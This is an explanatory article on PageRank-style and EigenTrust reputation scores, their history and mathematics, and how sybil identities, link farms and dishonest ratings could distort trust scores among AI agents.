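# PageRank-style reputation among AI agents, and how dishonest links defeat it

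## How does PageRank turn links into standing?

PageRank is a method for ranking the members of a network by the links among them. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, two computer scientists at Stanford University, published it in 1998 in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, as part of the design of a new search engine, Google. A web page ranks high if many pages link to it, or if a few high-ranking pages do. Modern search engines no longer use PageRank in its original form, as *Internet 3.0* (2025) points out, but the method has spread beyond the web. *PureRank* (2025) lists journal rankings, gene prioritisation and the assessment of systemic risk in finance among its uses.

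One of the newer uses of PageRank is for AI agents, which are AI systems that act, delegate tasks or buy services on someone's behalf. An agent may have to choose a partner it has never dealt with. Seliuchenko (2026), who proposes a reputation scheme for agents called *TrustFlow*, argues that star ratings and call counts fail at the scale at which agents operate, partly because they are easy to game and partly because they cannot pass trust along a chain of acquaintances. PageRank can pass trust along such a chain, and it needs only a list of links. A link is a recorded, directed relation from one participant to another that counts as an endorsement, such as a citation, hyperlink, rating, delegated task or payment.

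The resulting score is recursive, because each endorsement counts in proportion to the endorser's own score. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), a paper on reputation in large anonymous networks, describes this rule in terms of trust. A's evaluation of B is weighted by A's reputation, which in turn depends on others' evaluations of A, weighted the same way. The paper names PageRank as a core algorithm for computing such reputations, alongside later relatives such as EigenTrust.

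### A circular definition with a solution

Ordinary algebra can often find the participants' scores, even though the definition looks circular. A's score depends on the scores of A's endorsers, which depend on the scores of their own endorsers, who may include A. But each participant adds one unknown, its score, and one equation relating that score to its endorsers' scores, so there are as many equations as unknowns.

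Suppose that there are three agents. A has delegated work to B and C, B has delegated work to C, and C has delegated work to A. Let every delegation count as one link, and let each agent divide its score equally among the agents to which it links. Writing a, b and c for the scores:

a = c

b = a/2

c = a/2 + b

A receives all of C's score, because C links only to A. B receives half of A's score, and C receives the other half plus all of B's. The third of these relations follows from the first two, so together they fix only the ratio of the scores of A, B and C, which is 2 to 1 to 2. If the scores must add up to 1, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

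Mathematicians write these equations more compactly by putting the shares into a table M, with one row for each giver and one column for each receiver, and the scores into a list r. The equations then become r = rM, which means that multiplying the scores by the table returns the same scores. When multiplying a list by a table only scales the list by a common factor, the list is called an eigenvector of the table and the factor is its eigenvalue, which here is 1. Researchers therefore often call such measures eigenvector measures.

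The equations do not give usable standings for every network. If A and B link only to each other, and C and D link only to each other, the equations require only that a = b and c = d, so A and B could together hold 90 per cent of all standing, or 10 per cent. If A links to B and B links to nobody, the only solution gives both of them zero. A usable method has to handle both cases, and the earlier versions of the idea mostly did not.

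### From chess tables to search engines

In *Spectral Ranking*, a history of the mathematics, Vigna (2009) traces the idea to chess. In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed refining tournament results by giving each player the summed scores of the opponents he had beaten, plus half the scores of those he had drawn with, and then repeating the sum with the new scores. Edmund Landau objected in 1895 that the ranking would depend on how many times the sum was repeated. He looked for scores that another repetition would only multiply by a common factor, which means they form an eigenvector. Twenty years later Landau published an example, from correspondence with the mathematician Oskar Perron, in which small changes in the results produced paradoxical scores. Vigna reads this as Landau dismissing his own method.

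John R. Seeley, who did not know Landau's work, came to the idea in 1949 while studying friendships among children. According to *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010), he reasoned that the number of choices a child receives is a poor index of popularity because it ignores how popular the choosers are, and their popularity depends in turn on who chose them, in an "indefinitely repeated reflection". Seeley scaled each child's choices to add up to one, then wrote down the linear equations and solved them, without asking whether the solution was unique. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) observes that his score is equivalent to the long-run behaviour of a random walk. If someone moved forever from each child to a random one of the children that child likes, the time they spent with each child would be proportional to that child's score.

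*A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* (Katz, 1953) uses a different method, counting chains of choices, to build an index that allows for "who chooses as well as how many choose". A direct choice has weight a, a chain of two choices has weight a², and so on, where a is a number below 1 that stands for the chance that any one link is effective. A person's status is the sum of the weights of all chains that end at that person. The sum is finite as long as 1/a is larger than the largest eigenvalue of the table of choices.

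Katz's six-person example shows how much the change can matter. Four people choose F, three choose D and two choose A, so a plain count puts F first and A third. But the two who choose A are D and F, and with a = ½ the new index puts A first at 0.47, F second at 0.45 and D third at 0.41. The other three receive one choice each. E, chosen by D, scores 0.22, while B and C, chosen only by each other, score 0.04 each.

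In 1965, Charles Hubbell added an amount of status that each person receives from outside the system, regardless of what others think of them. His scheme also allowed negative endorsements. Franceschet notes that praise from someone with negative status then lowers the status of the person praised.

The version closest to PageRank came from the study of scientific journals. Eugene Garfield's impact factor, the usual measure, divides a journal's citations by the number of papers it has published, and it counts a citation from an obscure journal as fully as one from a leading journal. Pinski and Narin, in *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications*, proposed in 1976 to weight each citation by the standing of the citing journal. Let C(k,i) be the number of references that journal k makes to journal i, and let S(i) be the total number of references that journal i makes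 to anyone. The influence weight W of journal i is then

W(i) = Σ W(k) × C(k,i) / S(i), summed over all journals k.

Pinski and Narin started from equal weights and applied the formula repeatedly. They sped this up by squaring the table of shares, then squaring the result, and so on. Six squarings, equal to 64 rounds, were usually enough to fix the first three decimals of the weights. In data for 1973, *Physical Review Letters* had a weight of 3.42, where 1 is the average, and the much larger *Physical Review* had 1.42.

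Dividing by the references that the cited journal itself makes may look odd, and Vigna calls it "slightly bizarre". It makes W a measure of influence per reference given, so that a large journal does not score high merely for being large. The link with PageRank appears if one undoes the division. Let T(i) = W(i) × S(i), which Pinski and Narin call total influence. Then

T(i) = Σ T(k) × C(k,i) / S(k).

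Each journal now passes on its total influence in proportion to where its references go. This is exactly the rule of the three-agent example.

PageRank has a direct connection to earlier work on citations. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) reports that Page's patent application cited both Garfield's 1972 article on journal evaluation and the paper by Pinski and Narin. Brin and Page contributed a form of the score that works on any network, even one as irregular as the web, and showed that it could be computed at the web's scale.

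### The equation and the random reader

Let N be the number of participants and L(i) the number of links that participant i makes. The PageRank of participant j is

r(j) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(i)/L(i), summed over all participants i that link to j.

The number d is the damping factor, the share of a participant's score that passes along its links at each step. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. Participants split the remaining 15 per cent of all standing equally, regardless of their links. A participant's score therefore depends on how many others endorse it, how high their scores are, and how many others each of them endorses.

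This passage of the 1998 paper contains two slips. The printed formula has 1 − d where it should have (1 − d)/N, so the scores add up to N, not to 1 as the text states. The text also describes d as the probability that a reader gets bored and jumps elsewhere, but in the formula that probability is 1 − d.

One way to understand the equation is to imagine a reader who opens a random web page and keeps clicking. At each page, the reader follows a randomly chosen link with probability d = 0.85, and otherwise starts again at a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the fraction of time the reader spends there in the long run. The reader makes between five and six clicks on average before starting again, so an endorsement has most of its effect close to where it was made and fades along the chain of links. A path of k links carries a weight proportional to d to the power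 k. Vigna shows that PageRank's damping is in this respect the same as Katz's attenuation.

The fresh starts don't have to be spread evenly. The restart distribution sets how the remaining share, 1 − d, is divided among participants. The general form of the equation replaces 1/N with v(j), the portion that goes to participant j. Brin and Page suggested concentrating the distribution on one page or a group of pages, partly to tailor results to a user and partly because they expected this to make the ranking very hard to manipulate. A seed is a participant that is trusted in advance and from which the walk starts.

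PageRank needs a separate rule for participants that make no links, because a reader who arrives at one has nothing to click on. The web has many such pages, and among agents they would include any specialist that sells a service and delegates nothing. *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation* (2024) lists three common remedies: linking the participant to everyone, linking it to itself, or sending its score to an added dummy participant. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) distinguishes further variants by whether a stuck reader moves on at once or waits for the next fresh start.

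The treatment of participants with no outgoing links affects the scores. If such a participant is treated as linking only to itself, it keeps 85 per cent of its score from one round to the next. Its final score is then 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, times what it receives each round from others and from the restart. If it is treated as linking to everyone, that 85 per cent is spread across the network instead. When pure service providers do suspiciously well in a ranking of agents, the self-link convention may be the reason.

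### Four agents, round by round

Now add a fourth agent to the earlier three. D has delegated a task to C, and nobody has delegated anything to D. The links are therefore A to B and C, B to C, C to A, and D to C. With d = 0.85 and four agents, everyone receives 0.15/4 = 0.0375 from the restart, and the equations are

a = 0.0375 + 0.85 × c

b = 0.0375 + 0.85 × a/2

c = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (a/2 + b + δ)

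δ = 0.0375

where δ is the score of D. One could solve these by hand. With millions of participants it is far easier to guess the scores, put the guess into the right-hand sides, and feed the results back in until they stop changing. This is repeated multiplication, also known as the power method. Starting from 0.25 for everyone, the first round gives C a score of 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569, and A stays at 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.25.

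| Agent | Links received | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.373 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.196 |
| C | 3 | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.394 |
| D | 0 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

After one round C leads by a wide margin, and after two rounds A does. The order depends on when one stops, which was Landau's complaint about chess scores. The swings soon shrink, and from the twelfth round on every score is within 0.001 of its final value.

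In the final column, A scores almost as high as C, with one endorsement against three, because A's endorsement comes from C and C endorses nobody else. B's one endorsement comes from A, which ranks nearly as high as C, but A divides its support between two agents, so B ends up with about half of A's score. D's score comes only from the restart, yet D still passes 0.85 × 0.0375, or 0.032, to C, about 8 per cent of C's score. An agent that nobody has endorsed therefore has a little influence. Without the restart it would have none, and the scores for A, B, C and D would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.

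The restart distribution and the damping factor are both choices, and changing either one changes the scores, even in this small network. If all fresh starts fall on A, D's score drops to zero and A's rises to 0.452, ahead of C's at 0.356. If fresh starts are spread evenly but d is 0.5, D's score more than triples to 0.125, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks.

### Why there is only one answer

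Brin and Page's restart also removes the ambiguity of the two closed pairs. Once every participant can reach every other, by links or by a restart, exactly one list of positive scores adds up to 1 and stays the same when multiplied by the combined table of probabilities. The usual proof, which Franceschet sets out, uses an early twentieth-century theorem by Perron and Georg Frobenius.

A shorter argument also gives the speed of convergence, and Seliuchenko uses a version of it for AI agents. When we apply one round of the equation to any two lists of scores that each add up to 1, both lists receive the same restart shares, which cancel when we subtract one list from the other. This leaves the old difference, divided along the links and multiplied by d. Dividing a difference among several recipients cannot enlarge it, though some positive and negative parts may cancel, so each round shrinks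 the total difference to at most d times its former size. If two different lists both satisfied the equation, a round would leave them unchanged but also shrink the difference between them, which is impossible, so there can be only one solution. Any starting guess moves towards it, with an error after k rounds of at most a constant times d to the power k.

At d = 0.85 this means 43 rounds for three digits of accuracy and 142 for ten, by Franceschet's count. (Seliuchenko gives about 11 rounds for an error of 0.0001, but the formula next to that figure yields 57.) Each round takes longer on a larger network because there are more links to go through, but a larger network doesn't need more rounds, according to the lecture notes *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026). Brin and Page reported that a medium-sized workstation could rank 26 million pages in a few hours. According to Eldén's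 *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix* (2003), the table probably had between three and four billion rows by the end of 2003, and the power method and its variations were still the only practical way to handle it.

The rate d is a worst case. For the four agents, the error shrinks on average to about 0.6 of its previous size each round. The exact rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the combined table, which can never exceed d. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes the distance between 1 and that eigenvalue as the quantity that controls convergence. In large real networks, the eigenvalue tends to equal d. Eldén's note explains that it is exactly d if the links alone leave the scores undetermined, as they do with two closed pairs and on the web.

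None of this shows that d should be 0.85. A value closer to 1 makes the scores reflect the links more faithfully, but they take longer to compute. Three digits of accuracy take nearly 700 rounds at d = 0.99 and 10 at d = 0.5. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* calls Google's figure a compromise between fidelity and computing time, and *PureRank* describes the choice as still "delicate and debated". In a reputation system, the choice also matters because 1 − d is the share of standing that participants receive without anyone's endorsement.

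### Five assumptions about those who link

The mathematics guarantees that a unique score exists and can be computed. Whether a high score is a reason to trust its holder depends on who makes the links and why. Such rankings rely on the honest-linking premise that links come from separate participants and express their real judgement of the target. This premise combines five assumptions, and a network may satisfy some but violate others.

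First, each participant must have only one identity. In Seeley's classroom, a child could not enrol twice. Pinski and Narin wanted a measure that would stay the same if someone split a journal at random into smaller ones. PageRank with an even restart lacks this protection, because every new identity collects its own restart share and can pass most of it on. Agent D in the example could be a real customer of C or C's owner under another name, and the equation gives the same scores either way. A fake identity, or sybil, is one of several identities that the same party secretly runs. A link farm is a group of identities that exist to link to a target and raise its score. The target's possible gain can be calculated, and D's 0.032 already shows that some gain is possible.

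The links must also express judgement. Katz's first assumption was that the reported choices were accurate. He called this assumption "common to all sociometric work" but conceded that it was not strictly true. Pinski and Narin warned that any citation measure presupposes a free flow of citations, and that an editor who limits how often authors may refer to other journals distorts the measure. In their formula, if there are only two journals, the ratio of their weights equals the ratio of the citations each receives from the other, so a journal can raise its relative standing by citing its rival less. Among agents, the distortion may be innocent. An agent may send all its translation work to one service because the agent's developer made that service the default, in which case the links express no opinion of the service.

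PageRank divides a participant's weight among its links but doesn't limit how many links it can make. A participant with a hundred links gives each a hundredth of what it has to pass on, so, as Franceschet remarks, endorsements from "parsimonious" pages are worth more. A citation appears in an article that somebody had to write and somebody else agreed to publish, whereas two programs can exchange thousands of calls in an afternoon at almost no cost. Seliuchenko's scheme responds by giving extra weight to delegations that involve payment, on the grounds that money is a commitment that a hyperlink lacks.

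PageRank also assumes that those in good standing judge well. Brin and Page defended the recursion with the example of Yahoo, then the best-known web directory. They argued that a single link from its home page was meaningful because Yahoo would probably not link to a low-quality page. That was plausible for a directory, whose business was to select pages, but it is less plausible for an agent that became prominent by writing good code and now endorses a supplier of legal advice. Jon Kleinberg's HITS, a ranking method from the same years, separates quality from judgment by giving each page one score as an authority and another as a hub, or guide to authorities. But Franceschet points out that HITS is easier to manipulate, because a page controls its own outgoing links and can inflate its hub score by linking to well-known authorities.

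Finally, a single number can measure merit only if merit is of one kind. Pinski and Narin insisted that differences in weight between journals of different fields "should not be associated with quality", because the fields study different things and the weights are not meant to rank physics above chemistry. Seliuchenko makes the same objection for agents and replaces the single score with a list of numbers that records the areas in which an agent has its reputation. Under plain PageRank, if an agent has earned all its standing by reviewing contracts, that standing still counts in full when it endorses an agent that reads X-rays.

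## How did a way to rank web pages become a way to score trust?

PageRank counts every link as an endorsement, even one that appears in a warning about the linked page. Anyone choosing a partner needs a score that reflects how past dealings went. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed such a score in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, using nearly the same equation as PageRank. They designed it for peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers, called peers, send files directly to one another. These networks were anonymous, and malicious peers flooded them with decoy files that did not work or did not match their names. Since a malicious peer can produce any number of bad files, Kamvar and colleagues tried to identify the malicious peers rather than the files.

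### From a download to a score

After each download, the receiving peer i rates the sending peer j as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The balance of these ratings is

s(i,j) = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads.

Peers cannot simply add up one another's balances, because a malicious peer could report a balance of a million for its accomplice. EigenTrust therefore sets negative balances to zero and divides each remaining balance by the rater's total:

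c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σ max(s(i,k), 0), summed over all peers k.

The result, c(i,j), is i's local trust in j. Each rater's local trust values add up to 1, so every rater has the same total trust to distribute.

A peer i can then ask the peers it has dealt with for their opinions of a stranger k, and weight each opinion by its trust in the source. This gives the sum of c(i,j) × c(j,k) over all j. Asking the friends of friends adds another multiplication, and so on. If the network is well enough connected, the peers eventually arrive at the same list of scores, whatever opinions they started from. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) points out that this is PageRank with a damping factor of 1 if all of a peer's links count equally.

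The full method adds a restart, but only at seeds, which Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted peers. They suggest using very few, such as the network's designers. With p(j) for the share of the restart that goes to peer j, the score is

t(j) = (1 − d) × p(j) + d × Σ t(i) × c(i,j), summed over all peers i.

A peer that has no positive balance with anyone is treated as trusting the seeds. Unlike PageRank with an even restart, this method starts newcomers at zero, so a cheat gains no standing by coming back under a new name.

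Suppose P is the only seed and has a balance of 8 with Q and 2 with M. Q has a positive balance only with P, while M and its accomplice N rate only each other. Without a restart, all trust would eventually end up with M and N, because trust that reaches them never leaves. With d = 0.85, the scores are 0.36 for P, 0.24 for Q, 0.22 for M and 0.19 for N. The restart limits the pair's share, but they still hold 40 per cent of all trust, although P gave M only a fifth of its own. M and N would both have scores of zero if M had never satisfied P.

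File-sharing networks had no central server to do this calculation. A peer's score depends only on the peers that have downloaded from it, so each peer could collect their reports and compute its own score. But then it could lie about the result. EigenTrust instead assigns the calculation to several other peers, called score managers, and resolves disagreements among them by majority vote. A hash function selects the managers by turning a peer's address into an effectively random position in the network, so peers cannot choose whose scores they compute. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

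### What happened in the simulations

Kamvar and colleagues first had to decide how peers should use the scores. When 20 honest peers always downloaded from the highest-scoring source available, one peer came to dominate, a different one in each run. Early luck gave that peer more downloads, which earned it more trust. In later simulations, peers therefore chose sources at random, in proportion to their scores, with a 10 per cent chance reserved for peers with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn trust.

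Most of the simulated networks had 60 ordinary honest peers, three seeds and a varying number of attackers. Honest peers supplied a bad file 5 per cent of the time by mistake. The attackers had a strong position because they connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered many of the most popular requests.

| Attacker | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Always supply bad files and rate other suppliers of bad files highly | About 10% of downloads are bad with the score |
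| Collective | Always supply bad files; each gives all its trust to the next member of a ring | With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads are bad without the score and 10% with it |
| Camouflaged collective | Supply good files some of the time | At worst, 28% of downloads are bad with the score, when half the attackers' files are good |
| Spies | Supply only good files, but give all their trust to partners that supply bad ones | 500 good uploads buy about 5,000 bad downloads, against about 2,500 for camouflage |
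| Fake identities | Supply one bad file, then return under a new name | Not simulated; could take over the downloads reserved for newcomers |
| Virus spreaders | Supply one infected file in every hundred | Not simulated; EigenTrust does not address it |

The fall from 87 to 10 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost directly from the equation. Trust enters the network only at the seeds and moves only along positive balances. An attacker that always cheats never earns a positive balance with an honest peer, so no trust reaches it, and a ring of such attackers has none to pass around. The result depends on honest seeds. Kamvar and colleagues report that without any seeds, the same ring gained a great deal of trust.

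Camouflage and spies are harder tests, because these attackers earn some trust honestly. Camouflage partly defeats the attackers' own purpose, since they have to supply many of the good files they want to keep off the network. Using spies divides the work more efficiently, and honest peers never catch a spy supplying a bad file. Kamvar and colleagues expected attackers to prefer spies.

To deter fake identities, "The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" proposed requiring new users to do some work before joining, such as reading distorted text from an image. That test would not suit a network of AI agents, whose honest members are also programs. Scoring members by their balance of good and bad files has another limit. A member who shares 99 good files and one infected file scores very well, but the infected file may do more harm than the others did good.

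The simulations were small, with about a hundred peers and results averaged over five runs, though Kamvar and colleagues report that their conclusions held in the larger networks they tried. They also assumed that the score managers computed every score correctly, but a single collective with more than 40 per cent of the peers could have influenced the majority votes.

### What normalisation discards

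Dividing by the rater's total prevents a rater from inflating its influence, but it also removes most of the information about how much experience a rating is based on. The following cases apply the formula to a rater that has dealt with at most two peers, X and Y.

| Record with X | Record with Y | Local trust in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | No dealings | 1 |
| 100 successes | No dealings | 1 |
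| 51 successes, 50 failures | No dealings | 1 |
| 100 successes | 100 successes | 0.5 |
| No dealings | 1 success | 0 |
| 40 successes, 60 failures | 1 success | 0 |

A sole partner gets full trust after one success or a hundred, while two partners with a hundred successes each get half. A partner that fails almost half the time can also receive full trust. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that a stranger gets the same zero as a peer with a bad record, and that local trust is only relative, so two peers with equal values may both be excellent or both be mediocre. They accepted these drawbacks partly because the division spares the network from rescaling all the scores after every round.

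For AI agents, the loss of information also protects against inflated experience, because two agents that deal only with each other gain nothing by exchanging a thousand calls instead of one. But a well-regarded agent that has used only one supplier, and only once, gives that supplier all the trust it can pass on, based on a single call. A designer who wanted the amount of experience to count would need another way to stop agents from inflating it.

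### Is trust transitive?

EigenTrust assumes that trust is transitive: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A has reason to trust C. Christianson and Harbison (1997) had already rejected this assumption in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, where they noted how often people make it or set out to prove it.

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls trust only conditionally transitive. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, it does not follow that Alice should trust Eric with either task. The trust at every step has to concern the same kind of task and be of the right type. If Alice asks Bob to recommend a mechanic, she needs to trust his recommendations, which Jøsang calls referral trust. Bob needs to trust Eric's work, which is functional trust. In a longer chain, every step except the last must be referral trust.

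EigenTrust uses a single table of trust values for both trust in a peer's work and trust in its recommendations. In the product c(i,j) × c(j,k), the second factor measures how good k's files were for j. The first factor should measure how good j's recommendations are, but it measures how good j's files were for i. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in their reports. The spies in their own paper violate that assumption by serving good files but reporting dishonestly, which is why the attack works so well.

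Trust can fail to pass from one person to the next even when everyone is honest. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, argue that a recommender must be competent as well as sincere. Someone may greatly trust a friend as a doctor but ignore the friend's choice of mechanic because mechanics often cheat the friend. Even within one trade, they consider it reasonable to expect a skilled worker to judge other workers well, but say this doesn't necessarily follow.

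Separating the two types of trust would require one table for trust in recommendations, used for every step except the last, and another for trust in work, used for the last step. The first table is hard to fill because an agent would have to record whose advice led it to each partner and how the dealing turned out. Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to merge the two types because such detailed information is often unavailable.

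A sincere and competent recommender can still mislead, because good service may depend on who is asking. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish a partner's ability from its willingness. Suppose Y recommends Z to X. If Z works hard for Y out of friendship, X can infer little from Y's good experience. If Z works for Y only for money, X can reasonably expect the same service for the same pay. Recommendations are therefore more useful among agents that sell their services, as long as the seller treats all customers alike.

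Delegation creates a further problem. In another of their examples, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and Mary delegates the registration to Peter. John should not conclude that he can hire Peter directly, since Peter's work may have been good enough only because Mary checked it and stepped in when something went wrong. A recursive score that treats delegated tasks as links would still pass part of Mary's standing to Peter.

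Despite these objections, researchers still use the EigenTrust iteration. *EigenBench* (2025) applies it to language models that judge one another, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) runs it separately for each group of topics in a network of AI agents. Separating topics addresses the mismatch between child care and car repair. But the outcomes of an agent's dealings within a topic still determine how much its opinions count there, so trust in its work is not separated from trust in its recommendations.

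*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies agents whose results a program can check, and argues that chains of trust are not the main issue for them. Chains of trust become relevant again when the evidence consists of subjective ratings, reports from other organisations or other assessments that nobody can verify. Recommendations may then be the only evidence, and relying on a weak assumption about recommenders may be better than choosing at random.

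### Why distrust is harder to pass on

EigenTrust discards every negative balance. Keeping them would be hard, as Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) explain in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*. The score comes from a random walk that moves between participants according to probabilities, which cannot be negative. Adding a constant to make all the values positive does not help, because "no opinion" would then become positive too.

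There is also no obvious rule for combining two negative links. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, multiplying −1 by −1 gives +1, so A should trust C, as in the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. This makes sense if B's values are the opposite of A's. But if A merely thinks that B has poor judgement, and even B thinks C's judgement is poor, A has more reason to distrust C. Guha and colleagues suggest that each reading may suit different applications. They also note that multiplication can lead A to distrust itself, as when A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A.

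Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, object to the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Nobody, they argue, would choose a doctor because that doctor is distrusted by people they themselves distrust. The proverb also makes trust in the last person in a chain of distrust depend on whether the chain has an odd or even number of people. Jøsang adds that if Bob is a liar, his warning against Eric might count in Eric's favour, but Bob may have foreseen that and given the warning to help Eric.

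Guha and colleagues tested several rules on data from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and could mark other users as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which gave them a reason to cheat. It added the distrust option partly because of this. The data had 131,829 users and 841,372 links, 85 per cent of which expressed trust. The researchers hid one link at a time and tried to predict whether it expressed trust or distrust.

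Guha and colleagues compared three treatments of distrust. One ignored it. Another, "one-step distrust", passed trust along chains but applied distrust only at the last step, so a user's distrust of someone counted but the distrusted person's opinions did not. The third passed both along by multiplication. They combined these treatments with different ways of following links, adding up steps and turning the result into a yes or no, which gave 81 schemes, and used each scheme to make 3,250 predictions. Because always answering "trust" would be wrong only 15 per cent of the time, they also reported errors on a subset of 996 links, half of them distrust.

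| Treatment of distrust | Error on all links | Error on balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| One-step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Multiplied along chains | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Always answer "trust" | 15% | 50% |

The first three rows use the settings that produced the best result of all 81 schemes. One-step distrust did best with these settings. Multiplication did better with some others, but with the least suitable ones it was wrong 36.8 per cent of the time, far worse than always answering "trust". The rule for turning a score into a yes or no mattered even more than the treatment of distrust. When one-step distrust used a single cut-off based on the overall proportion of trust, its error on the balanced subset rose from 14.7 to 25.3 per cent. The best rule took the users the rater had already judged and compared the target with those whose scores were closest to the target's.

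These results support transitivity less than one might expect. One method looked for users with similar tastes, rather than concluding that A trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C. If two users trusted the same person, it inferred that each might also trust anyone else the other trusted. With one-step distrust and the best rule for deciding yes or no, this method had an error of 15.9 per cent on the balanced subset, against 16.2 per cent for direct chains. The experiment also measured how well a scheme predicts whom a user trusts, not whether that person deserves trust.

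Distrust adds information partly because people often distrust others close to them in the network of trust. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) found that on Epinions, about 83 per cent of users who distrusted someone could reach that person through at most three trust links. A score based only on trust would therefore often recommend people the user already distrusts.

Later work on Epinions and two other sites gives some reason to reject the proverb. In *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks*, Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) used machine learning to predict the hidden links considerably better than Guha and colleagues had. If the enemy of an enemy were generally a friend, the network as a whole should divide into opposing factions, but they found essentially no evidence of that. They did find evidence of an approximate ranking, in which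 users trust those above them and distrust those below. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, then A should distrust C as well. The pattern is less clear among small groups of users, where both theories explain part of the data. A negative link can also mean different things, depending on why someone made it, as *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) points out.

Borgs and colleagues propose letting distrust lower a person's standing but ignoring a distrusted person's opinions of others. They weight the trust and distrust that someone receives by the standing of each source, subtract the distrust from the trust, and set the total to zero if it is negative. EigenTrust instead removes negative balances before adding. Suppose that two participants with equal standing put all their weight on X, one trusting X and the other distrusting X. The two cancel under the rule of Borgs and colleagues,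 so X gets nothing, whereas EigenTrust drops the distrust and X still gains from the trust.

That rule also makes false accusations effective. A participant can use its weight to distrust a competitor, which then loses standing even if it did nothing wrong. Seliuchenko's scheme for AI agents also has negative links but uses them for moderation flags, so its protection against false accusations depends on who may raise a flag and what evidence they need.

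## What would count as a link between AI agents?

Anyone computing a recursive score for AI agents first needs a list of the links between them. On the web, links are part of the pages that contain them, so Brin and Page could collect them by downloading pages. Most dealings between agents leave no such public trace. When one agent calls another, usually only those two agents and any platform that carried the call have a record of it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that no single party may be able to see the whole state of an economy of agents, because many different people and organisations control the agents.

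A designer can get links by asking agents to report their dealings, using the logs a platform already keeps, or reading payments from a blockchain, a shared ledger that is usually open to everyone. These methods produce different kinds of links, and any weakness in the links also weakens the score.

### What each kind of link proves

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) matches the claims an agent might make with the records that could support them. A ledger transaction can support a claim of payment, a signed delivery receipt can support a claim of service, and a checker's identity and deposit can support a claim that someone checked the work. Each record proves only one narrow event, but the honest-linking premise also requires that the two parties are separate and that the link expresses a real judgement.

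| Link | Who can see it | What the record proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | The two agents and any platform between them | One program contacted another | Whether the result was any good |
| Delegated task | The two agents, unless they publish the record | The delegator approved the work | How hard the task was, and whether anyone independent checked it |
| Rating or vouch | Often everyone | An account expressed an opinion | Whether the account ever dealt with the target, and who runs it |
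| Payment | Everyone, on a public blockchain | Money moved between two addresses | Whether both addresses have the same owner, and whether the buyer was satisfied |

Delegated tasks can leave better evidence than bare calls. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that an agent that has checked a piece of work should sign a credential stating who did which task, when, and to what specification. The delegator can't later deny having approved the work. But an agent can still build an impressive record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and a malicious delegator can set genuine tasks and then falsely report that they failed. Subcontracting also hides links. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C, and B may have reason to keep C's identity private. Under the proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, so A has to trust B's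 checking.

In *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, the client locks up the payment in advance, the provider submits the work, and the provider gets the money only if an evaluator approves. *ERC-8183* recommends counting a completed job in the provider's favour. But the client may act as its own evaluator, and if one party runs both the client and the provider, a completed job shows only that this party moved its own money. Independent evaluators would provide better evidence, but they are expensive for small jobs. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a one-dollar minimum, when a typical payment between agents is one cent.

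Ratings seem the most natural links because they are meant to express a judgement. The 2025 draft of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, set out rules for a public feedback registry. Under it, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to give feedback afterwards. This tied the feedback to an agreed task but also let agents choose who could rate them. Proof of payment was optional. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the version that went live in January 2026 bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, and that feedback is rarely tied to an interaction anyone can verify. The ban applies only to wallets, so an owner can get round it by using a second one.

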